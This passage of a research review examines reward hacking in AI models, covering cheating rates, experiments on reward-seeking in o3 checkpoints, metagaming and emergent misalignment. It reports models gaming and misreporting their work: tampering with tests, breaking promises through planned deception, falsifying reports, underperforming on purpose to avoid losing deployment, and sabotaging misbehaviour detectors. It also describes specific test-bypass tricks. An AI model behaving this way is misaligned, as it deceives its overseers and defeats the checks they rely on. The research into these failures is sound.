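Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain why rates range from under 1% to over 60% among models from leading developers. The range probably reflects how each company trains its models, although the results can't show which part of the training was responsible. The newest OpenAI models are at the bottom of the range, which would be hard to explain if more reinforcement learning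 inevitably brought more cheating.

The low rates don't show that these models have stopped cheating in general. Gray Swan tests ordinary tasks, while METR's highest rates came from long and difficult ones. Gray Swan's definition is also broad. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A developer can reduce this kind of carelessness without reducing the problem that the risk argument is about.

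### Fewer hacks, but more elaborate ones

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable models cheat more often. On comparable tests, the cheating rate has risen from one model to another in some cases and fallen in others. Who developed a model now seems to be a better predictor of its cheating rate than how capable it is.

There is more agreement that hacks have become more elaborate. Rogero traces a progression from agents that stumbled on a high-scoring trick, like the boat that circled in a lagoon, to models that deliberately tamper with tests, and then to the attack on Hugging Face. He also argues that agents often escalate when developers close off an easier way to cheat. His examples are striking cases from different models in different situations, so they don't measure how elaborate a typical hack is. Part of the change also comes from greater access, since the boat-racing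 agent had no internet connection to misuse. Still, a model can't carry out an exploit beyond its ability, so more capable models should be able to carry out more elaborate hacks, even if their average hack is no more elaborate. Many hacks by capable models remain simple, such as looking up a published fix.

The type of hack matters more than the rate for the third link of the risk argument, that misbehaviour survives correction or escapes detection. A judge that gives zero reward to the hacks it recognizes does not reduce the reward for the others. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs contain a crude hack and 0.5% contain a subtle one, and training removes nearly all the crude hacks. The total falls from 10.5% to just over 0.5%, but the subtle hacks are as common as before and now make up most of the total.

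## Are the models pursuing reward, the task, or neither?

The same hack can have different causes, so counting hacks doesn't reveal what a model was trying to do. Suppose a coding agent can't get one test to pass, so it writes code that recognizes the test and returns the expected value. It may be repeating a trick that earned reward in training, without aiming for reward. It may have mistaken "make the tests pass" for the whole request. It may be trying to finish the task and have found no other way, or it may be trying to get a high score from whatever grades its work. These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

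| Explanation | Should stop the hack | Should not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced habit | Removing the cues that set it off | Convincing the model that the grader no longer rewards it |
| Misread instruction | A clearer request | Making the task easier |
| Wish to finish the task | An honest way to finish that is just as easy | Convincing the model that the grader rewards something other than finishing |
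| Wish for reward | Convincing the model that the grader rewards something else | A clearer request, if the grader still rewards the hack |

*Model Incrimination*, a study of six staged environments, starts from the same difficulty, that a worrying action can have a benign cause such as confusion. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues planted a note for DeepSeek R1 to find, in which an earlier copy of the model appeared to admit replacing a test's hard questions with trivial ones to hinder weapons development. When R1 was then asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it sometimes answered no. Singh and colleagues concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour, although the answer looks like a conspiracy between two copies of the model. None of the other models they studied behaved this way.

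A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to why it acts. In one test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to track an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut that to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. To find out why a model acts, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes too.

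### Turner's argument and the reply

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputed the assumption that a model trained to get reward will want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites him for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing the concept of reward.

The update rule in basic reinforcement learning shows how. After the model takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, training changes its parameters θ by

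Δθ = η Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to that action, ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and η is a small step size. Gₜ is the return, the sum of this reward and later ones, discounted by γ:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In a policy-gradient update, the return is only a multiplier that sets how strongly training reinforces an action. The model need not observe the return, and the update does not depend on why the model acted. In CoastRunners, for example, reward shaped the behaviour of a boat that circled in a lagoon, but there is no reason to think that the boat had any notion of a score.

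The reply is that before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about unit tests, reward models and how developers train systems like it, so it can form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Højmark and colleagues expect training to favour this, because working out what the grader rewards works in almost any environment.

A model that aims for the grader's approval can earn more reward in training than one that does what the designers intended. Suppose the grader is faulty in a fraction f of training environments, and the model that does what the designers intended gets no reward there. If the approval-seeking model goes unrewarded only where it misjudges the grader, in a fraction m of environments, it earns more whenever m < f. For example, if the grader is faulty in 5% of environments and the approval-seeking model misjudges it in 2%, that model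 collects 98% of the available reward and the other collects 95%.

A large enough set of habits could also collect 98%, so this calculation doesn't refute Turner. His argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, and the reply shows that training can favour it in a model that understands its situation. Researchers have to measure whether a given model became reward-seeking.

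### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, their test separates two targets that coincided during training, but the researchers change the model's beliefs and keep the task the same.

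Putting the belief in the prompt doesn't work well. In one trial, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. It may have been seeking reward, or it may have taken the block as an instruction. More capable models often recognize such a set-up as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

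The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model with synthetic documents, in the following steps.

1. They chose neutral choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" or an explicit loop. The others were single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.
2. They described a fictional world in which a certain party prefers one style. The parties were the automated grader used in training, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.
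3. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. These covered only what the party prefers and never showed an AI system acting on it, since a model could otherwise just imitate the example.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another party prefers loops, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed.
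5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

The documents describe a second party because describing only one caused a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that aims to please users might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users prefer that style too. If the documents give the user the opposite preference, the model has to choose between pleasing the user and pleasing the grader.

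Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often style f appears when the grader G prefers it and the other party D prefers the opposite. The simplest measure of reward-seeking is the gap

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also compare log-odds, replacing each rate R with log[R/(1 − R)], because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

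### Siding with the grader

They applied the test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different stages of training). All four came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, so none is the model OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

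The most striking result concerns honesty rather than style. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then faced a task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

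| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The pattern recurred in a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified a regulatory report.

Some form of deference to the grader best explains most of what the late checkpoint did. Both copies received the same prompt, so neither a misreading of it nor a fixed habit explains the gap by itself. A model that only wanted to finish would have broken its promise under either belief. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they picked by hand, the checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether tests pass, and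 planned what it called "explicit deception".

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed it. When the model learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten. This honesty was real in that the model did what it had promised, but it depended on a belief about grading that could change.

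The test also gave a clear result for two open models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

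This is evidence against the habit explanation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn to skip every difficult test without considering the grader. Such a model would have no reason to change how it writes lists. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one exploit seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader in general. Kimi changed much less, so the effect can be weak. Redwood Research had independently got the impression that Kimi absorbed the training less.

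### How far to trust the measurement

A test that always identified the grader as the party a model was trying to please would produce the same main results. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify each version's target with the test. On short Python problems, the test was right every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 points.

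On the other three sets of tasks, the test got one comparison wrong, making the model trained to please users appear to favour the grader slightly over them. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new role least well. Training did shift it toward the user. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that changes in a gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

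Comparing checkpoints also has a weakness, because the documents about the grader may be more convincing than the rest. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a bias can't explain a difference between checkpoints, but that holds only if the bias stays the same size. It would grow if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The steadier gaps between other parties would not rule this out, because a gap near zero stays near zero when exaggerated. The researchers examined whether later checkpoints absorb the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

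Each number comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the numbers are also less precise than one would expect from the sample sizes. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by up to 4 points, although the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. The 78-point gap is much larger than that variation. All the evidence of an increase during ordinary capabilities training comes from one run, so it is unknown whether the trend holds for other developers' models.

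Even a perfect measurement would leave some doubt about the motive. A model might see itself as a helpful assistant and believe that whatever the grader rewards is what people want. It would score as a reward-seeker, but better information about what people want might correct its behavior. The late o3 checkpoint doesn't fit this description well, because in the transcript above it recalled a preference of its developers and then acted against it.

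### Reasoning about the evaluators

Models also discuss their graders without any special documents. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. In one example, o3 considered whether hidden tests would detect that it had got around a requirement.

Metagaming became more common during the same o3 capabilities run, in tests of both alignment and capability. The model also remarked more often that it was in an alignment test, a narrower behaviour that rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, although it had not trained on any such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, because in the report-falsification test metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also developed its own vocabulary, including "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and OpenAI's researchers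 had to read many transcripts before they understood these words.

This fits the increase in reward-seeking, but a model can also think about its grader and then ignore it, or satisfy its grader without mentioning it. OpenAI found that misbehaviour did not consistently rise with metagaming. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, reasoning about oversight increased a lot during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended near where it began. OpenAI concedes that the written reasoning did not reveal why the model misbehaved.

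The results after alignment training bear on the third link of the risk argument, about correction and detection. The table compares the model at the end of capabilities training with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
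| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

The first row could mean that alignment training succeeded, or that the model still works out what the grader wants but no longer writes it down. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. Work at Anthropic suggests that the second possibility is realistic. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

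Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates come from different models and count only reasoning that the models wrote out.

### Wanting reward, and wanting what reward brings

Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which value the grader's approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek approval as a means to another aim, such as avoiding changes to themselves or gaining influence later.

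Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this division leaves out several similar motives. Training and testing select for whatever keeps a pattern of behaviour in the model, and reward is only one step in that process. A model might instead want to be the version its developers deploy, even when this lowers its reward. Redwood Research calls the whole family "fitness-seekers". Wanting deployment is about as simple as wanting reward, and it applies in every training environment. A schemer seeks fitness only to serve a long-term aim, which takes an extra step of reasoning. Redwood Research suggests that this step might fade if training never uses it.

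Another variant pursues only the return on its current action, the Gₜ in the update rule. If developers give a single reward at the end of an episode and don't discount it, every action has the same return, so this model behaves exactly like one that pursues reward over the whole episode. It might still be safer, because seizing control would require it to coordinate many actions while choosing each one only for that action's own return.

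All of these motives lead to similar behavior when the grader works, but to different behavior once a model concludes that nobody is grading it or could correct it.

| Motive | Under a working grader | Once oversight has ended |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Does what the developers intend | Carries on as before |
| Terminal reward-seeking | Does what it believes earns reward | May act as though a grader were still present, or let other motives take over |
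| Wanting deployment | Does what keeps it in use, sometimes at the cost of reward | Tries to secure its position |
| Instrumental reward-seeking | Earns reward in order to protect another aim | Has no further reason to please a grader and pursues that aim |

Models in the second row are the hardest to predict, because "reward on this episode" may not refer to anything in their situation. Redwood Research thinks such a model might keep behaving as if it were in training, which could make it fairly well behaved if its graders had been good. There is no similar reason to expect good behavior from an instrumental reward-seeker, because it behaved well for a purpose that no longer exists once oversight ends.

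The experiment with synthetic documents can't distinguish these motives, as Højmark and colleagues say. Both copies of the model believe that a grader exists, and the documents change only what they believe it rewards. A model that wants approval for its own sake responds to that change in the same way as one that wants what approval brings. To separate the motives, researchers would have to change what the model believes will follow from a high score. If it believed that the best-scoring version would be withdrawn, a terminal reward-seeker should still try for the top score, while a model that wants deployment should deliberately score lower.

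Redwood Research proposes giving a model real control over its own training inside a sealed environment to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that pursues reward for its own sake should take the offer even though this exposes it, while a model that pursues deployment would decline. But the test depends on the model treating the offer as real, despite good reason to expect that its developers will step in. Redwood Research also warns that training against the behavior these tests reveal could select for models that are better at avoiding detection.

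### Self-interest or confusion?

In an existing test, shown in the second row of the table of o3's results, the model took an arithmetic test after reading in the documentation that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. The released o3 deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples. A model that wanted only the highest score would not do this. OpenAI concludes that the model was motivated at least partly by the consequences for deployment or for its capabilities.

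Singh and colleagues ran a similar test and suspected that the models had misunderstood what the testers wanted. The standard prompt began with a statement that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. A model that then read that a high score would prevent deployment might reasonably infer that the testers wanted a low one. The researchers tried two separate changes to clear up this misunderstanding without telling the model to do its best. In one, they removed the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the passage about consequences as being for developers only. In the other, they moved that passage into a changelog, with a note that the policy still applied but that models shouldn't see it during testing. With either change, both R1 and o3 stopped underperforming.

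The second change is more informative because it left the threat in place, so a model that cared about its own deployment still had a reason to fail. But both changes also hint that the model should ignore the threat, and a model that only weakly preferred to be deployed might follow that hint.

The researchers who tested o3 also reported evidence against confusion as a complete explanation. They ran the test with prompts that did not mention deployment. With the shortest of these prompts, o3's accuracy still fell by 10.6 percentage points when a high score would lead to the loss of deployment and knowledge, but it did not fall significantly when a high score would only update a spreadsheet or make the model lose points. One of the researchers who had proposed confusion accepted that these results answered the objection about the prompt, and agreed that their original conclusion about o3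 had been too strong.

The claim about o3 is also modest. Those who defend it attribute only some of the underperformance to a motive related to deployment, and they don't claim that o3 has a drive to preserve itself. Even that much isn't certain, because a model may assume that its developers generally want to deploy what they build, so o3 could have failed the test on purpose to help them.

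## Does learned reward hacking spread to other misconduct?

A model that has learned to cheat on coding tests may have picked up a narrow habit, or it may have become more willing to deceive and sabotage in general. The second link of the risk argument requires a goal that holds across situations, so the difference matters. Researchers test this by training a model to hack one kind of task and then observing how it behaves on others, where training never rewarded misconduct.

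### From flattery to reward tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat. It could earn reward at first by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

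That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the rate was very low. After Denison and colleagues trained the model to stop cheating on the early tasks, it still tampered, but less often.

The graded series may also matter less than it seems. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) used a similar series, beginning with flattery, and found that models trained to be honest could learn to hack some of the tasks just by reflecting on earlier attempts within a conversation. Its prompts made cheating easy to think of by telling the model that it was in reinforcement learning, that its code sandbox persisted between episodes, and that neither the user nor the training process could see its reasoning.

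### Hacking in Anthropic's own training environments

The strongest evidence that reward hacking spreads to other misconduct comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic. The researchers took a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and told it about three ways to cheat on programming tests. A program could exit early with a code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that causes failed tests to be reported as passed. The model learned about these tricks from synthetic documents in one version of the experiment and from the prompt in the other.

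MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the tricks worked there. As the model learned to hack, its scores also rose on tests of other misconduct, which the training had not rewarded. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious aims behind a harmless answer. When it worked on the code for the researchers' own project, it tried about 12% of the time to sabotage tools for detecting misbehaviour. It also cooperated with malicious actors.

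This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it earlier in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that it can also start from behaviour that developers reward by accident.

They then tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback on ordinary chat prompts. It behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests. The corrective training probably didn't fully carry over to agentic work because it contained only conversations. More varied safety training worked better. This matters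 for the third link because a developer who tested only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, for example because it helps them find faults in their environments. The model still learned to hack, but Dubiński and colleagues report that its misalignment on other tests fell by 75–90%. The evaluations did not include the permission, so the model was not simply following it.

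MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the original training text had taught the model to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. Reinforcing a hack would then strengthen those behaviours too, but only if the hack was forbidden, so the spread would depend more on what the hack means in its context than on the hack itself. Rogero notes that inoculation also lets developers see where their environments are exploitable, though nobody understands well why it works.

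### Learning from examples of harmless hacks

Taylor and colleagues (2025) used a simpler approach in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuning models on about a thousand examples in which an assistant gamed a stated grading method. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. After this training, GPT-4.1 hacked in new settings and preferred graders that knew less about the subject. In some answers unrelated to grading, it also imagined ruling as a dictator or tried to avoid being shut down.

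So the effect can appear even when the hacks are harmless and training doesn't use reinforcement learning. But these models learned to imitate examples that someone else had prepared. A model trained on a thousand examples of an assistant that always games its instructions may infer the rest of that assistant's character from stories in its training data. In the Anthropic experiment, training reinforced the model's own actions, which is closer to how developers train coding agents.

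### Replications and a null result

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread of reward hacking to other misconduct and the benefit of inoculation in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They described the hacks in the prompt and trained the model for a single pass on contest problems based on ImpossibleBench, with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to hack. With inoculation, misalignment stayed close to the level of the runs without hacking.

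The misalignment score averages ten measures. One tests for blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and another for framing a colleague for a legal violation. The other eight are ratings of simulated conversations, and some of these cover mild faults, such as whether the model did something disappointing. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more sabotage. The model also had little chance to earn reward honestly, unlike a model in ordinary training, because the tests used to train it were wrong.

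Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair vulnerabilities. Afterwards the model's answers endorsed hacking, even when an opponent argued against it, and it rated its own hacks more favourably. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

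Part of that gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model do worse on the blackmail test. But the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. In another experiment, they used documents to link hacking with consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their consequences. The base model did not already associate the two. This time the documents worked, and models that learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. The experiment also means that developers can't judge how hacking will affect a model by asking what it thinks of hacking.

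The effect is less reliable in other models. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the Anthropic study with open models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Their models consistently learned to hack, but the broader misconduct varied between models and tests and was often rare, so there was little for inoculation to prevent.

Another team found almost no spread. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both models learned to cheat, and they cheated more in unfamiliar environments too. But their misconduct rates were about zero on six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before the training. Both models can develop emergent misalignment, since they did so when the team fine-tuned them on insecure code. The team also told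 the models during training that hacking was evil, the opposite of inoculation, and still saw no broader misconduct.

This result fits the evidence that gpt-oss-120b pays more attention to its grader after it has learned to hack. A model can apparently become more focused on reward without becoming malicious. The varied tasks may have taught these models a collection of tricks, rather than the single identity as a cheat that a few reliable tricks might encourage. The training may also have been too short or too narrow. Too many things changed at once to tell which explanation is right.

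### Were the models set up to hack?

A natural objection to the Anthropic study is that the researchers arranged the outcome. They chose environments with known flaws and told the model how to exploit them, whereas real developers try to prevent such exploits.

The reply is that the environments came from real training and the documents supplied knowledge the model could have learned elsewhere. Developers already find models hacking during ordinary training without such documents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* defends a similar method by arguing that coding models may read documentation about testing software before reinforcement learning begins.

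The controls support this reply up to a point. Jose and Stastny trained some models in a version of their environment with the flaws repaired, and these models did not show the same rise in misalignment. So knowing about the hacks was not enough to cause the rise, and the model had to learn to use them. Inoculation also reduces the spread while leaving the flaws and the hacking in place, which is hard to explain if the spread is just an artefact of exploitable environments.

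However, the null result came from the experiment that gave no descriptions of the hacks. Documents and prompts that discuss "reward hacking" may lead a model to see separate tricks as one kind of misbehaviour, and then to misbehave in other ways. A model that discovers the same tricks by itself might learn only that they work. The experiments also differ in their models and tasks, so nobody has settled whether the descriptions explain the different results. The objection leaves open how often hacking would spread in ordinary training, but it doesn't refute the finding that hacking can spread.

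### Misconduct behind a trigger

A model that looks well behaved after a remedy may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and looked for it after three common remedies. They asked models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and repeated the questions with cues from the harmful training data. In the first two rows below, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python text. In the third, it was a note about preparing class materials.

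| Remedy for training on insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in harmless chats (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users request the code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The first row is the most worrying because developers routinely combine data from many sources. If some of that data rewards misconduct, the rest may confine the problem to prompts that nobody thinks to test. The second row is much less worrying because later training removed nearly all of the misalignment, even with the cue present, and what remained appeared on only two of the eight questions.

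An inoculation prompt can also become a trigger for the behavior it was meant to prevent. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when it received a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its responses to that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when there was no system prompt. When the training prompt was restored, they made the claim almost every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so developers can't assume that results from one prompt will hold for another.

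These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and didn't involve reward hacking, so they don't show that the inoculated Anthropic model had hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues say it might have fewer because it learned from its own outputs and reasoned before answering, and because hacking a test is less closely tied to evil than posing as Hitler.

They tested the first two reasons on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 saw the inoculation prompt again, 21.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's outputs and 11.6% if trained on its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

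### Released models that cheat

Many released models hack their tests, but their other behaviour rarely resembles that of the misaligned Anthropic model. OpenAI found no case in which o3 took on a malicious persona during the capabilities training that made it reason more about its graders. This is weak evidence that hacking doesn't spread to other misconduct, because successful hacking was very rare in that run. METR did not find extreme power-seeking outside artificial scenarios, which is more relevant because it covers models that cheated often.

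The misconduct that does accompany cheating in these models is usually closely tied to the task. For example, a model may fail to admit the cheating or may fake records of it. Hiding a hack helps it succeed, so a model can learn this kind of deception without any general wish to do harm. That incentive would not explain a model sabotaging a detector unrelated to its current score, as in the Anthropic experiment.

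Researchers also can't isolate the effects of hacking by studying released models, because developers give these models extensive alignment training. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using inoculation when training Claude. The absence of broader misconduct could mean that hacking seldom spreads, that these measures work, or that evaluators haven't found the triggers. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would have to train two copies of a production model that differ only in whether they learned to hack, and publish how both behave on agentic tasks.

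### From one agent to another

Hacking can also spread between models without further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, researchers at Meta and Duke University used two small open models that had learned tricks from the Anthropic study. One had mainly learned the configuration file trick, and the other the early exit. Each model gave another agent programs that it had written for different problems and that had passed their tests. The second agent used these programs as references for its own work. The researchers counted its program as a hack if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that blocked the tricks.

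The table shows how often selected models submitted such hacks after receiving ten programs.

| Receiving model | Configuration file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

The gap between the columns suggests that some of this was uncritical copying. A configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup, and an agent that receives one from a colleague with working code has some reason to keep it. A bare command to exit is harder to mistake for part of a solution, yet several strong models copied that too. Most of the smaller open models copied neither trick, possibly because they lacked the skill.

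The researchers also removed the original hacker and let each agent pass its successful programs to the next. Whether the hack survives depends on how many honest solutions compete with it, as a simplified version of their analysis shows. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks and each agent sees k of them. It sees a hack with probability of about kx, and then copies it with probability θ. If an agent that sees no hacks passes with probability u, the fraction in the next round is about

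x_next = (kθ/u) x

The hack therefore spreads if kθ is larger than u. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, kθ is 0.5, so the hack dies out on easy tasks, where u might be 0.8, but grows by two-thirds each round on hard ones, where u might be 0.3. In the experiments, honest solutions tended to replace hacks on the full set of tasks, but hacks often persisted on hard tasks. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early-exit trick became more common, and agents justified it more and more persuasively.

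Plans written in ordinary language also contained the hacks. Some agents that assigned work to others did not hack themselves but sometimes came to favour agents that did, because the hacking agents appeared to succeed more often. Fewer hacks got through when either the programmer or a separate agent reviewed the code, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

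## What would turn a misspecified objective into a catastrophe?

Most of the hacks recorded so far did little lasting harm. Someone has to rewrite the program that only passes its visible tests, and the boat that circles in a lagoon loses a video game race. Some people argue that stronger systems will do more harm, because a better optimizer finds outcomes that its designers never thought to forbid. Several researchers have put this argument into mathematical form, which shows the assumptions it requires.

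### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score as far as it can.

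If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, so it would not have settled yet. It has this incentive even if it has no hostility toward the things it sacrifices.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and no attribute allowed below zero.

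| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state. Further optimization undoes the gains and leaves the designers worse off than when they started. Their objective was sensible at first, because revenue and quality were scarce and easy to increase, but it became a bad one once the system had increased them.

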